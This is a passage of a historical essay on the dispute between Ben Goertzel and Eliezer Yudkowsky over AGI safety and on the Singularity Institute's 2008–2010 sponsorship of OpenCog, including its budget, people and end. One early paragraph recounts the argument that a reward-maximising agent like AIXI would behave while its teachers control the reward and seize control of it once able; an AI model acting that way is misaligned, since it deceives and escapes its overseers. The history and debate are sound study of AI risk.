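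In May 2002 he compared the problem to the weather, where plausible theories about stability had collapsed once scientists understood chaos. He suspected that the real study of goal stability would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky objected that, unlike weather, a mind trying to improve itself makes choices about where it ends up. Anyone who saw only random drift, he argued, would overlook the forces that could prevent it.

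Yudkowsky was right that a mind can correct its own mistakes, as a copyist can by checking each copy against the original. Goertzel's objection was that the standard the AI checks itself against is what changes. *Creating Friendly AI* had suggested that the AI treat the goals its programmers gave it as evidence of what they had meant, so that it would always have something outside itself to check against. This is a good idea, but it only works if the AI correctly understands what "meant" means, and Yudkowsky had not shown how to program that.

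The 2003 exchange, on a separate mailing list about AGI, was more heated. Yudkowsky challenged Goertzel to test his methods on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that might be producing what it observes, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but Hutter had defined it completely, so nobody could defend it by promising to add a feature later, as Yudkowsky thought people did with their own designs.

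Yudkowsky claimed that Goertzel's strategy for teaching an AI morality, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity without any warning. Roughly, this is because an agent that values only its reward has good reason to behave while its teachers control the reward, and to seize control of it as soon as it can. If Goertzel failed to spot the problem, Yudkowsky wanted him to count it as a "practice loss" and admit that he was not ready to create a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky added that Goertzel did not have to stop work on Novamente.

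Goertzel answered that he had not thought hard about AIXI. He was typing his emails at about 90 words a minute between other tasks, and in half an hour he had to leave for a meeting about possible funding for Novamente, after which he had a paper on gene networks to finish. He could spend only about 30% of his time on pure AGI, and he said that what he noticed about AIXI in spare moments was a poor guide to what his team would notice in a system they knew far better. Yudkowsky replied that being tired and overworked does not protect researchers from the consequences of their mistakes. Goertzel's defence was partly fair, but the shortage of money that had slowed his research was now also a reason for not thinking about its safety.

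Neither man persuaded the other, though Goertzel conceded some points. He called AI morality "a deep and nonobvious challenge", credited Yudkowsky with demonstrating this, and said he was not at all sure that informal intuitions would be enough. But he still expected to learn more from experiments than from theory. By February 2004, when he wrote his essay on managing the singularity, he was promoting his own ideal, "Voluntary Joyous Growth".

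Yudkowsky had changed his mind more than Goertzel, but in the opposite direction. He said he had originally expected to find that AI development was hard to get wrong, which would have let him relax.

### "If Novamente should ever cross the finish line"

In December 2004, Goertzel forwarded an appeal for $80,000 to get Novamente controlling a simulated body by the end of 2005. He also listed the main complaints about the design from people who believed AGI was possible, none of which concerned safety. They thought it had too many parts, needed a better learning algorithm, included too much hand-written programming, and should let logic emerge by itself.

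Yudkowsky made one within weeks, writing in January 2005 that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die", and that if he did not believe this he would be working for Goertzel that instant. The sentence became better known later, when a LessWrong reader quoted it and asked how the two had resolved their argument. The image of a finish line came from their 2003 exchange, where Goertzel had taken it to mean an AGI whose development benefits both people and machines, but in Yudkowsky's sentence it can only mean an AGI that works.

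Yudkowsky also thought that people like Goertzel greatly underestimated how hard it was to build an AGI. In 2003 he told Goertzel that anyone who understands a mental ability well enough to program it should immediately see whether AIXI has it. He suspected that Goertzel could do this only for the abilities he had already programmed, which would mean that the rest of the design was mostly hope. His chapter on global risk opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it".

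In the same December 2004 message, Goertzel answered the complaint about learning algorithms by saying that Novamente's two main methods would probably be enough. If integrating them more deeply let the system learn programs of 500 to 1,000 parts, he wrote, it would "almost surely" need no other algorithm. He had not yet shown that the methods could learn programs of that size.

Yudkowsky wrote about AGI builders again in his essays of September 2008, two months after OpenCog's launch. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled trying to argue with individual would-be AGI creators until he met one with a funded project who turned out to be a creationist. An earlier one had planned to rely on evolutionary algorithms. When Yudkowsky more or less persuaded him that this was unsafe, the man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky considered this vain, because it assumed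 that the project had come close to working. He judged his own designs from 1997 just as harshly, because he thought they were barely coherent enough to have done anything.

In another essay that month, he described the researchers at AGI conferences as above-average scientists who fell well short of leading figures in AI such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig. Personal impressions like these are weak evidence about who will succeed. Shane Legg, who came from the same small circle, co-founded DeepMind within two years.

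Yudkowsky thought the honest response to the difficulty was to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet". In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says he did this himself, though it lowered his standard of living. By that test, Goertzel was not ready, because he did not know how to build an AGI or how to make one safe.

A person can consistently believe that a project would be deadly if it succeeded and that it will fail. Someone who takes the danger seriously will try to stop the project, while someone confident that it will fail can leave it alone, or even help it for other reasons. Yudkowsky later leaned toward the more relaxed view and said that he and Goertzel each considered the other mostly harmless.

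That view is safe only while the forecast of failure holds. Yudkowsky joked in his chapter that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. As computers become cheaper, researchers can replace understanding with brute force, so a team that was harmless in 2005 might be dangerous by 2025. His remark about working for Goertzel also seems odd if he was sure Novamente would fail, since he would have had little reason to join. He may have been exaggerating, or in 2005 he may still have given Novamente a small chance of success.

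### A theory nobody had finished

Nobody had a theory of Friendly AI, which was the obvious objection to waiting for one. In 2003 Goertzel said that Yudkowsky's writings gave him no basis for even a rough, intuitive estimate of the chance of disaster. Yudkowsky conceded that his published work did not establish his conclusion. He said he had reached it from a "vast body of unpublished theory" that would take at least a book to explain, and that he had described one of the ideas to only two other people.

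Yudkowsky suggested that Goertzel treat him as people ought to treat a physicist whose work they cannot follow, by checking the conclusions they can and using the results to decide how far to trust the rest. This is sensible advice, but physicists have also convinced thousands of colleagues who tried to prove them wrong. Goertzel had only Yudkowsky's word, and even if the claim about AIXI was correct, he could have learned little from it about the odds with Novamente.

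Hibbard found gaps in Yudkowsky's published work. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) wrote that the Institute's earlier guidelines had relied on words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. The definitions matter because an AI meant to correct mistakes in its own goals has to know what a mistake is. According to *SIAI critique*, when someone defended the guidelines as being about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard replied that values can only be derived from other values. He thought the newer theory of collective volition, later called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, had removed the vague terms but left other problems unsolved.

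One of these was politics. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI and accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process. He drafted an enforceable regulation at the Institute's request. Others doubted that the theory was possible. In May 2004 another participant told Yudkowsky that he had a hard time seeing how anyone could make an AI provably safe. Goertzel made the same objection in public some years later.

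A theory of Friendly AI was still missing a decade after *Creating Friendly AI*. In an interview published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the Institute, whether the Institute's team could build tools to address the problem or should concentrate on raising awareness. Tallinn wanted the team to try. He thought doing nothing would be much worse, even if it was too early.

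Waiting for a theory that may never arrive can be very dangerous. In the invented example from the previous section, other technologies pose a 1% yearly risk and the theory cuts the danger from AGI from 30% to 10%. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the theory takes less than 25 years. If it takes longer, humanity would have had a better chance with an AGI built immediately.

Yudkowsky had once been impatient himself. He explains in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he noticed the problem of Friendly AI in 2001 but did not say "Stop", because he had grown up thinking of the future as indestructible. To someone who believes that, delay has only drawbacks. By 2003 he thought an AGI built without a theory had no significant chance of turning out well. If the danger without a theory is 99% instead of 30%, it is worth waiting almost 450 years for the same theory. The case for waiting therefore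 depended mainly on the claim that nobody could get an AGI right by accident. When Yudkowsky pressed this claim on Goertzel, he had not yet published his main reasons for it.

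## How the Singularity Institute came to sponsor OpenCog

In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that everyone would die if Novamente ever succeeded in building AGI. Three years later, Goertzel was Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, and the Institute was paying programmers to turn part of Novamente's engine into open-source software. Nobody at the Institute seems to have published a full explanation at the time, but a draft plan, a newsletter, the project's web pages and some later arguments on LessWrong show fairly well who contributed what and narrow down the likely reasons.

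### Goertzel's title and his actual duties

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates Goertzel's appointment as Director of Research to September 2007. In the Scary Idea post that IEET republished, Goertzel writes less precisely that he took the title when the Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and he dates that funding to 2008. The earlier date looks right, because the Institute's draft plan of 9 January 2008 already lists him in that role. He probably took the title while OpenCog was still at the planning stage.

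Goertzel's title suggested a bigger job than he had. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a biography from this period, describes him as "responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division". Goertzel writes that OpenCog was the only research he directed there. Other people ran the rest, which was fine with him, and occasional discussions about working in a more unified way changed nothing. He thought this was normal for a small, new organisation. Yudkowsky evidently didn't work under Goertzel in practice, though his title of Research Fellow might suggest that he did.

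Goertzel apparently did the job without pay. Someone at the Institute, probably Yudkowsky, later wrote on LessWrong that Goertzel "never received any salary from us". The writer was objecting to a description of Goertzel as a former Institute researcher, so he had a reason to play down the connection. But the project's own list of the people the Institute paid does not include Goertzel either. He was also running two companies at the time, Novamente and Biomind.

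Goertzel did some theoretical work in this period that was much closer to the Institute's main concern than OpenCog's code was. At the end of August 2008, he posted a paper on his blog (Goertzel, 2008) about whether an AI that keeps modifying itself would drift away from its original goals. He and Yudkowsky had argued about this in 2002. He warned readers not to be fooled by the equations, because he had neither proved anything nor answered the question, and had used mathematics only because he found it the clearest way to express some speculative ideas.

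### What the Institute and Novamente contributed

*The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki in early 2009, names the Institute and Novamente as founding sponsors, with the Institute mainly supplying money and Novamente supplying people and code. In January 2008 the Institute began paying Gustavo Gama, a systems programmer, to work on OpenCog full time, and Joel Pitt, an AI developer and PhD candidate, to work on it part time.

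The draft plan from the same month gives a rough idea of how much the Institute meant to spend. It was version 0.1, and its sections on the Institute's mission and goals contained only the word "Text", but it already listed OpenCog first among the core projects, ahead of research fellowships and the Institute's public events. Somebody later added a note saying that the plan was "highly out of date" and should be removed from the wiki.

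| Planned spending, January 2008 draft | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $188,000 | 48% |
| Administration | $78,000 | 20% |
| Outreach | $75,000 | 19% |
| Operations | $49,800 | 13% |
| Total | $390,800 | 100% |

The Institute had $568,842 in hand, enough to cover almost a year and a half of spending at this rate.

The $188,000 research budget covered the fellowships as well as OpenCog. Yudkowsky's salary helps to estimate how much was left for OpenCog. The Institute's tax filing for 2009 shows $95,000 for him, but he explained that this covered thirteen months, because the payroll company had paid him early for January 2010. That comes to about $88,000 a year, and he believed his pay had been roughly the same in 2008. If the Institute planned to pay him from the research budget, about $100,000 remained for OpenCog and any other research.

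The sum was tiny by Webmind's standards. But Goertzel had estimated in 2001 that $100,000 would employ six engineers in Brazil for six months, so the sponsorship could well have covered one full-time programmer and one part-time developer for a year. It was also more than the $80,000 he had been trying to raise for Novamente in December 2004.

The Institute's spending on OpenCog is harder to establish. In 2011 a supporter went through its tax filings and sorted the spending into categories such as officers' pay, contracts and programs, none of which separates OpenCog from other work. The filings do show that the Institute could afford a new project. In 2007 three large donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave it a total of about $323,000. The next year was the only one between 2002 and 2009 in which it spent more than it took in, apparently by using up the surplus from 2007. OpenCog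 probably accounts for part of that deficit, but Yudkowsky's salary also rose by a fifth in 2008.

The arrangement gave Goertzel a conflict of interest. As the Institute's Director of Research, he led a project that its donors paid for, and he also ran Novamente, the company whose software the project started from. Nothing suggests that he misused this position, and Novamente was giving away code it could have kept. But it also stood to gain if outside programmers improved tools it used.

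### The February 2008 newsletter

On 28 February 2008, the Institute told its supporters that it was sponsoring OpenCog, a "long term initiative" and free software framework on which people could develop beneficial AGI together (Emerson, 2008, *February 2008 Update*). Goertzel would lead it, and David Hart, who ran a company called Atlantis Blue and had become the Institute's Director of Open Source Projects, would help him manage it. Gama and Pitt would write the first version. Emerson invited volunteers to join a discussion group so that the team would know who was willing to help once the software was ready.

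OpenCog was meant to save researchers from building every AI program from scratch. Someone with a new learning method, for example, could plug it into OpenCog, let it share a store of knowledge with other people's reasoning and language programs, and see whether they worked better together than alone. The project borrowed its way of working from Linux and Python, successful software projects that volunteers around the world help maintain. After version 1.0, contributors could replace components, or even try a different design for the whole mind, as long as their code was good enough.

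On this description, the Institute was paying for shared tools and not for Goertzel's own theory of intelligence, which made OpenCog easier for it to sponsor. In practice the two were hard to separate, because Goertzel's design, OpenCog Prime, was the framework's reference implementation, the example that shows other developers how to use it, and the plans for OpenCog Prime were meant to shape those for the framework. Emerson mentioned that Goertzel was chief executive of Novamente, but not that OpenCog had started from Novamente's software.

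The rest of the newsletter would have given supporters little reason to suspect a serious disagreement. Emerson reported that Goertzel and Yudkowsky had spoken at the same event at Santa Clara University a month earlier, and recommended both men's recent writing. Goertzel was also organising the first AGI conference with Bruce Klein, the Institute's Director of Outreach.

In a separate passage on safety in the newsletter, Emerson wrote that open-source AGI raised ethical and social issues that "deserve serious analysis", and that the Institute's staff and colleagues were heavily involved in this analysis. He fairly summarised the argument for open development that Hibbard was about to present at the AGI conference. He added that the open approach also carried "obvious risks" as the system became more intelligent, which he expected people to discuss at a workshop after the conference.

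Emerson's main reassurance was that OpenCog would at first "fall extremely short of AGI", so its developers would face the deeper ethical issues only later, even if the project was highly successful. This forecast was correct, but as a safety plan it was very close to Goertzel's position and far from Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had argued that developers who leave Friendliness until later may not notice what is missing until it is too late. The Institute had also planned in 2000 to keep its AI private. Emerson did not say how anyone would recognise when the code had become too dangerous to share, and by then the copies people had already downloaded could not be recalled.

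### OpenCog's first year

Sources give different launch dates for OpenCog, mainly because it did not launch all at once. Wikipedia dates the first release to 21 January 2008, but five weeks later Emerson was telling supporters that the team had not set a release date. Wikipedia's date may be the day the project first appeared online. In March the developers were aiming for a release in the second half of the year and publishing parts of the framework as they became ready. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the project's start to July. January is the better date for the sponsorship, because the Institute started paying Gama and Pitt that month.

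That summer Google became the third sponsor through its Summer of Code, a program that pays students to work on open-source software. Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) reports that the company funded 11 students to work on OpenCog and on OpenBiomind, a related project for analysing biological data. If each worked for three months, they put in 33 months of work, more than Gama and Pitt could do in a year, though students take time to learn a complicated system.

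The post on Google's blog describes Filip Maric's project as the best of these. He worked on a popular open-source program for parsing English, which means working out how the words in a sentence relate to one another. Maric rewrote the program's core to treat parsing as a logic puzzle, in which the computer looks for a set of yes-or-no answers that satisfies every rule. His version found the best readings of a sentence faster than the old one, though it needed a couple more months of work. Another student, Cesar Maracondes, worked with Pitt on moving Probabilistic Logic Networks, Novamente's reasoning system, from the company's private code into OpenCog. Two of the other projects the post singles out were for OpenBiomind.

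Goertzel was closely involved in the daily running of OpenCog, even if he left the Institute's other research alone. In May 2008, Hart told the developers that Goertzel had asked him to announce the students on the Institute's blog and had agreed to let the developers send their daily progress reports to a public mailing list (Hart, 2008, *OpenCog Planet Blog, GSoC post, new lists, daily reports to opencog-dev*). Pitt promised to write two blog posts a week based on his own reports.

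The Institute gave the project an audience as well as money. About 30 people came when the developers held a meeting in Mountain View that October, some because they had heard about OpenCog at the Singularity Summit.

OpenCog did not include all of Novamente's code. In *Has anyone here ever tried to contribute to the OpenCog project?*, a would-be contributor complained on LessWrong that huge parts of the code were missing because they belonged to Novamente, so nobody else could compile or run the project. He accused Goertzel of withholding the missing code until someone paid him. An OpenCog developer replied that the team had released all the major features after cleaning them up during 2008 and 2009. Novamente had other interesting features, the developer said, but its programmers had written them in a hurry for commercial contracts, and it was easier to rewrite them.

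Both could be right about different periods. In November 2008 the reasoning system, which Goertzel considered essential, was still being moved from the private code, so the public version lacked an important part of the design for most of its first year. This made it less dangerous, if it was dangerous at all, but also gave outsiders less of the oversight Hibbard had hoped for.

### "Mostly harmless"

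People who took the Institute's warnings seriously found the appointment baffling. The best-known discussion of it began by accident in January 2010, while Goertzel still had the title. In *Advice for AI makers*, Armstrong (2010) asked LessWrong readers how to advise someone who would try to build an AI whatever anyone told him. Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI would take several geniuses a decade or two. He added that AGI was fortunately very difficult too, though less so, which was why the people dabbling in it had not yet killed everyone. Armstrong replied that the man had defended himself similarly, saying he was unlikely to make enough difference to create much risk.

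After reading Goertzel's essay on the collapse of Webmind, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent contributor to LessWrong, joked that if the thinking machine had been nearly finished, Goertzel was apparently responsible for the stock market crash of 2000. The joke relies on the anthropic principle. If the machine would have killed everyone, people could only find themselves in a world where something had stopped it. Dai added that the Institute's choice of Goertzel as research director had always puzzled him, and that the essay made it more puzzling. He had seen no sign that Goertzel had changed his mind about the dangers since 2001, as Yudkowsky had.

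Dai also pointed out that Goertzel was helping the AI researcher Hugo de Garis with a project at Xiamen University, which had a grant from the Chinese government. He asked how the Institute could persuade anyone to give up building AGI when its own research director was helping to build one in China. He had asked a similar question before and got no answer. He concluded from the silence that the appointment was a compromise in some internal power struggle, which the two sides had agreed to keep secret. He wondered whether to accuse the Institute publicly of not taking existential risk seriously, in the hope of strengthening the side he agreed with.

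Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were "both convinced the other is mostly harmless". When Dai asked whether the Chinese funding had changed his view, Yudkowsky said de Garis was about a hundred times more harmless than Goertzel. Another reader asked how much of Goertzel's harmlessness came from sensible thinking about the risks and how much from a perceived inability to build anything dangerous. Yudkowsky answered, "Wholly perceived impotence."

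Goertzel's post later that year suggests that Yudkowsky had described both sides correctly. Each man thought the other had a dangerous idea but too little influence to do much harm with it. Goertzel called the Scary Idea potentially harmful, said that it would do real damage if more people believed it, and was glad that so few did.

Dai objected, with good reason, that even if Goertzel could never build an AGI himself, his position might help him raise money for people who could. Yudkowsky said that the reverse was far more likely, which the other reader took to mean that the title might make it harder for Goertzel to fund risky work. Yudkowsky did not explain why it would. Dai also asked what the public would think of an institute that warned about AI and employed such a research director. Nobody from the Institute answered that question in the thread.

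The same objection applies even more strongly to OpenCog. An open framework is meant to let strangers build things that its founders could not. Yudkowsky's low opinion of Goertzel's abilities was therefore a weak guarantee of the project's safety, because a more talented programmer could have taken the code and completed the project. To call OpenCog harmless, he also had to believe that the code would be of little use to anyone else trying to build AGI. He may well have believed this, since he thought most of Novamente's design was hope, but he made a different claim to Dai.

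### Why the Institute sponsored it

Yudkowsky's answer explains why he put up with the project, but not why the Institute sponsored it. People rarely pay for something just because they expect it to fail, so the Institute must have wanted something from OpenCog.

The Institute probably sponsored OpenCog partly because it still intended to produce an AI. Developing a safe AGI was its official mission, but nobody there was writing one because Yudkowsky thought it was too early to start. Goertzel had a design, some working code and a group of experienced programmers, so he was an obvious choice for anyone who took the mission literally.

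Emerson, the executive director, seems to have been such a person. The Institute insider who said that Goertzel had drawn no salary also wrote that Emerson had at one point "thought it would be a good idea" to fund one of Goertzel's projects. When a reader objected that the title of Director of Research was bound to confuse people, the insider was willing to "just call that a mistake on Tyler Emerson's part". The insider may have had a motive to blame a colleague who had left, but Goertzel, who had no such motive, also connects the Institute's support with Emerson's time in charge.

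Emerson would presumably have needed the board's agreement, and people who thought like Yudkowsky did not dominate the board in January 2008. According to the draft plan, its members were Emerson, Brian and Sabine Atkins, Michael Raimondi and Ray Kurzweil, but not Yudkowsky himself. Goertzel later named Kurzweil among the well-informed futurists who rejected the Scary Idea, so at least one director probably was not alarmed by an attempt to build AGI.

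The Institute also wanted to be taken more seriously. A reader in Armstrong's thread quoted a comment in which someone from the Institute complained that whenever it did what its critics said would make it more credible, "nothing much changes". People said they would not support an organisation that wrote no code, so the Institute started OpenCog. They objected that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so it made Goertzel Director of Research. The commenter said that only the support of famous people, such as Thiel's donations and Kurzweil's place on the board, had seemed to help.

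The author was almost certainly Yudkowsky. He wrote about the Institute as "we", and a reader who replied to him credited him with the line "people are crazy, the world is mad", a saying of Yudkowsky's. He was writing at least two years after the decision and had not been in charge, so his account is better evidence of how the decision turned out than of what Emerson was thinking. Still, his account makes sense. As another commenter pointed out, Goertzel had a doctorate, could program and had written books on AI, all of which help in raising money to build a superintelligent machine.

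There is no sign that anyone at the Institute in 2007 saw the title as a way to keep an eye on AGI researchers and perhaps influence them, as some readers have suggested. An organisation that feared AGI would have had reason to stay close to the people trying to build it, and Goertzel knew most of them, but that motive doesn't explain why the Institute paid for programmers.

Dai's theory of a secret compromise is also probably too elaborate. The Institute's leaders did disagree about the project, at least in hindsight, but Goertzel describes a small organisation where people worked separately and never got round to coordinating. Most likely, Emerson wanted the Institute to have a software project and a scientist with academic credentials, Goertzel could offer both cheaply, and Yudkowsky did not think the project dangerous enough to fight over.

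If so, the donors fared worst. Anyone who gave money in 2008 because the Institute had finally started writing code helped pay for software that Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, expected to fail and thought would be deadly if it succeeded. Emerson may have sincerely believed in OpenCog, so the newsletter was not necessarily dishonest, but supporters could not have learned Yudkowsky's view from it.

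## Why the sponsorship ended and what each side did next

The sponsorship ended gradually during 2009 and 2010, and nobody at the Institute seems to have announced that it was over. The Institute's payments to OpenCog, its role as the project's official sponsor, and Goertzel's title of Director of Research probably ended at different times. The best account of all three is a few sentences in Goertzel's October 2010 post on the Scary Idea.

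### What Goertzel said happened

In the post, which IEET republished, Goertzel writes that the relationship between the Institute and OpenCog "diminished substantially" when Emerson passed the leadership to Michael Vassar. The Institute then decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus. "After a bit of delay", Goertzel concluded that it made no sense to remain Director of Research when he wasn't directing any of the Institute's research.

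He described no quarrel. He stayed on as an Advisor, which he said was going great, and enjoyed serving with Vassar on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation that he chaired. He also credited the Institute with getting OpenCog started. In the rest of the post he attacked the Institute's central belief at length, so he was willing to disagree in public, though he may have wanted to stay on good terms with people he still worked with.

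### Dating the three endings

Goertzel gives the order of events but no dates after 2008. The handover from Emerson to Vassar is the easiest event to date. Vassar introduced himself to supporters on 16 February 2009 in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009). He wrote that he had left an online music-licensing firm and had been taking over the Institute's management "over the last few weeks", and he asked donors and volunteers to contact him instead of Emerson.

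The end of the funding is much harder to date. The Institute began paying Gama and Pitt in January 2008, and by October 2010 Goertzel was writing about its funding in the past tense. There is only indirect evidence for the period in between. Google's page for the project in the 2009 Summer of Code, *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the Institute as the sponsor and describes OpenCog as the umbrella for all the Institute's applied research. But Google paid the students, so the Institute could have lent its name without spending anything. Someone may also have copied the description from the year before.

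Goertzel kept his title after Vassar arrived. When he and Pitt had to write their final report on the 2009 program, Goertzel asked the students for short summaries of their achievements and signed the message "Director of Research, SIAI". He probably sent it in late summer or autumn, since the students had results to report. In January 2010, LessWrong readers were still discussing him as the Institute's research director, and Yudkowsky replied without correcting them. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says only that he stepped down in 2010.

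| What ended | Last good sign of it | First sign that it had ended | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute's payments | 2008 | October 2010 | 2009 |
| Its role as official sponsor | Summer 2009 | October 2010 | Late 2009 or 2010 |
| Goertzel's title | January 2010 | October 2010 | Between January and October 2010 |

The first of these dates is the least certain because it rests mainly on Goertzel's statement that the relationship shrank when the leadership changed. He kept the title of research director for at least eleven months after that, so for most of 2009 he held it while the Institute was losing interest in his only project there.

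### A new president with other plans

The change of leadership is the best-supported explanation for the end of the sponsorship. Goertzel describes it as the turning point, and Vassar's plans support his account. A draft of the Institute's plans from a year earlier had put OpenCog first among its core projects, but Vassar's introduction discussed research at some length without mentioning OpenCog.

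Vassar wanted to publish more work like Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, survey experts on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be, and possibly study the biases that affect how people think about AI. He also wanted to recruit more research fellows and make grants to outside scholars. His example of work worth promoting was *Machine Super Intelligence*, Shane Legg's doctoral thesis on the theory of intelligent machines. Legg, who had won an academic prize from the Institute's Canadian branch, was a former Webmind programmer, but Vassar was interested in his theoretical work.

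The only software in these plans was a tool that would let users enter their estimates for future technological developments and show them where those estimates conflicted. For example, a user can't be right in giving AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and also right in giving only a 50% chance that computers will be fast enough for it by then. The Institute put a version of the tool online later in 2009 as *The Uncertain Future*.

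Vassar's omission of OpenCog would prove little by itself, since a short introduction does not have to mention every project, but it fits well with Goertzel's account and with what the Institute did that year. The board also changed. In January 2008 its five members included Emerson, the project's main supporter, but not Yudkowsky. By 2011 its members were Vassar, three large donors who had recently started giving, and Yudkowsky, who expected OpenCog to be harmless only because it would fail.

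The change in leadership explains when the relationship weakened better than it explains why. Another president might have kept OpenCog going, since it cost little and had already attracted students and volunteers.

### From writing an AI to studying how to make one safe

The sponsorship probably ended partly because the Institute's mission changed. Until 2009, the mission in its tax filings was to develop a safe AGI. In 2010, it became to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, support research on safe AGI, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. Under the new mission, a framework for building AGI was useful only if people could learn something about safety from it.

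Goertzel offered a similar explanation. He wrote that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should stop building AGI and look for a design that could be proved safe in advance. He added that this was why the Institute's research group was not trying to do any practical AGI work. He was describing the Institute in 2010, and he doesn't say that the same belief caused it to drop his project. But he had worked with these people for three years and would have had a good idea of what they believed.

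Most of the Institute's visible work in 2009 was finding and training people rather than developing Friendly AI theory. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February and finished the Sequences, his long series of essays on rationality, in April. The Institute also set up a Visiting Fellows Program, which recruited many of its participants through LessWrong. By 2011 the Institute was telling would-be researchers that it wanted "breadth of mathematical experience, not coding skill as such", which was nearly the opposite of what OpenCog needed. It did not hold its first mathematical workshop until November 2012.

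The change does not seem to have followed a formal strategy at first. Luke Muehlhauser, who became an intern in April 2011, says in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that one of his first jobs was to spend more than a hundred hours with everyone in the organisation writing its first strategic plan. The board then ratified it. The Institute must therefore have dropped OpenCog before it had an agreed plan for judging the project, which makes a gradual loss of interest more likely than a considered decision to abandon software.

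### Whether the Institute could still afford it

The financial crisis of 2008 is a plausible cause. The Institute depended on a few wealthy donors, it had just run its only deficit in years, and a new president would have looked for savings. It also spent less in 2009 than in 2008, which is consistent with its having stopped paying OpenCog's programmers. But the tax filings do not list OpenCog separately, so the savings could have come from elsewhere.

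The Institute also found money for other things in 2009, when it held a bigger Singularity Summit than the year before and started the Visiting Fellows Program. It took in more than it spent that year, apparently before counting losses from theft. In November an intern, Amy Willey, discovered that people who had worked for the Institute had stolen from it. The thefts that year totaled $118,803, slightly more than the 2008 draft budget seems to have left for OpenCog and any other research besides Yudkowsky's.

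The theft cannot have started the decline, because Willey discovered it about nine months after Vassar took over. It may have made any new grant to OpenCog less likely. However, neither Goertzel nor anyone at the Institute seems to have blamed a shortage of money, and the Institute was choosing to spend money on new programs. A shortage may have forced it to choose between programs, but that does not explain why it chose others over OpenCog.

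### Whether Goertzel had become an embarrassment

By January 2010, Goertzel's appointment was puzzling LessWrong readers such as Wei Dai, and someone at the Institute later wrote that it had not helped win over critics. If the title confused people and added no credibility, the Institute's leaders had good reason to be glad when Goertzel gave it up.

There is no direct evidence that anyone asked him to. He presents it as his own decision, and the surviving complaints came either after the relationship had weakened or from people outside the Institute. These complaints could have hastened the end of the title in 2010, but they are a poor explanation for what happened in 2009.

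Goertzel also kept a connection with the Institute for years. LittleSis' *Ben Goertzel has/had a position (Advisor) at Singularity* reproduces a biography he wrote in mid-2011, which describes him as an advisor to the Institute. An undated biography from the Brain Preservation Foundation lists him as an advisor under the Institute's present name, so he or the foundation still considered him one after the name changed in January 2013. An organisation that was simply ashamed of him would have been unlikely to keep listing him as an advisor. It might well have preferred that title to "Director of Research", though, since nobody expects an advisor to speak for the organisation.

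The sponsorship most likely ended because OpenCog lost the one person at the Institute who had really wanted it. Vassar had other plans, Yudkowsky had never believed in the project, and the Institute was moving away from seeing its mission as writing an AI. Goertzel and Vassar were on good terms, so they probably let the arrangement lapse without much argument. Money and embarrassment may have made this easier, but both explanations are mostly inference.

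### OpenCog finds other backers

OpenCog did not depend on the Institute for long. Google's 2009 page lists eight student projects, which show what OpenCog's developers were trying to do as the Institute's funding was ending. One student wanted to connect the virtual dogs to OpenCog's language software so the dogs could understand simple sentences about their surroundings. Another planned to extend MOSES, the program-learning method from Novamente, to evolve neural networks as well.

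A third project dealt with memory. OpenCog kept its whole network of Atoms in working memory, which is fast but limited. The student proposed to keep the full network in a large database and load only the Atoms that mattered at the moment. Importance scores from Goertzel's simulated economy would determine which Atoms to load, one of the practical uses long expected of that economy. If the system was reasoning about a ball, for example, Atoms about balls and gardens would stay in memory, while Atoms about grammar would stay only in the database until the system needed them to speak.

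By mid-2011 OpenCog had its own foundation, chaired by Goertzel. Google Summer of Code's *The OpenCog Foundation* (2014) describes a Delaware nonprofit whose board is elected by people who have contributed substantially to the software. The project had also become more international than it was under the Institute. A team in Hong Kong was working on intelligent game characters, and a new laboratory in Addis Ababa had a staff of five. Other developers were spread over several continents, and some of them used OpenCog in commercial and government work.

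OpenCog's technical progress was slower. In 2009 a student set out to write software that would turn its internal description of a sentence back into natural English, and in 2014 the same student returned to improve it. Others that summer were still trying to get Probabilistic Logic Networks to draw conclusions from two or more English sentences, or to work out what a word like "it" refers to. Goertzel had said in 2001 that a machine able to converse was at most two years away. Thirteen years later his project was still working on the basic steps, though these are hard problems and students come and go.

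The money came from a changing mix of sources, including the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Jeffrey Epstein's foundation and Hanson Robotics, which makes robots with expressive human faces. Goertzel was already the company's chief scientist in mid-2011, and OpenCog began supplying it with AI in 2013. According to the AI podcast TWIML (*Ben Goertzel*), he led the software team behind Sophia, the company's best-known robot. OpenCog's developers also wrote a module that models a robot's emotions and drives.

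Sophia made Goertzel's work far more visible than virtual pets had, but she posed the same difficulty as the pets. A robot with a lifelike face can hold an audience's attention without being very intelligent, so its popularity is weak evidence of how capable its AI is.

In 2017 OpenCog became a founding member of Goertzel's next organisation, SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs can offer services to people and to one another. For instance, a program that summarises documents could pay another to translate them first. The marketplace uses a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls, and its founders raised money by selling digital tokens for use there. When the tokens went on sale that December, demand was several times the supply.

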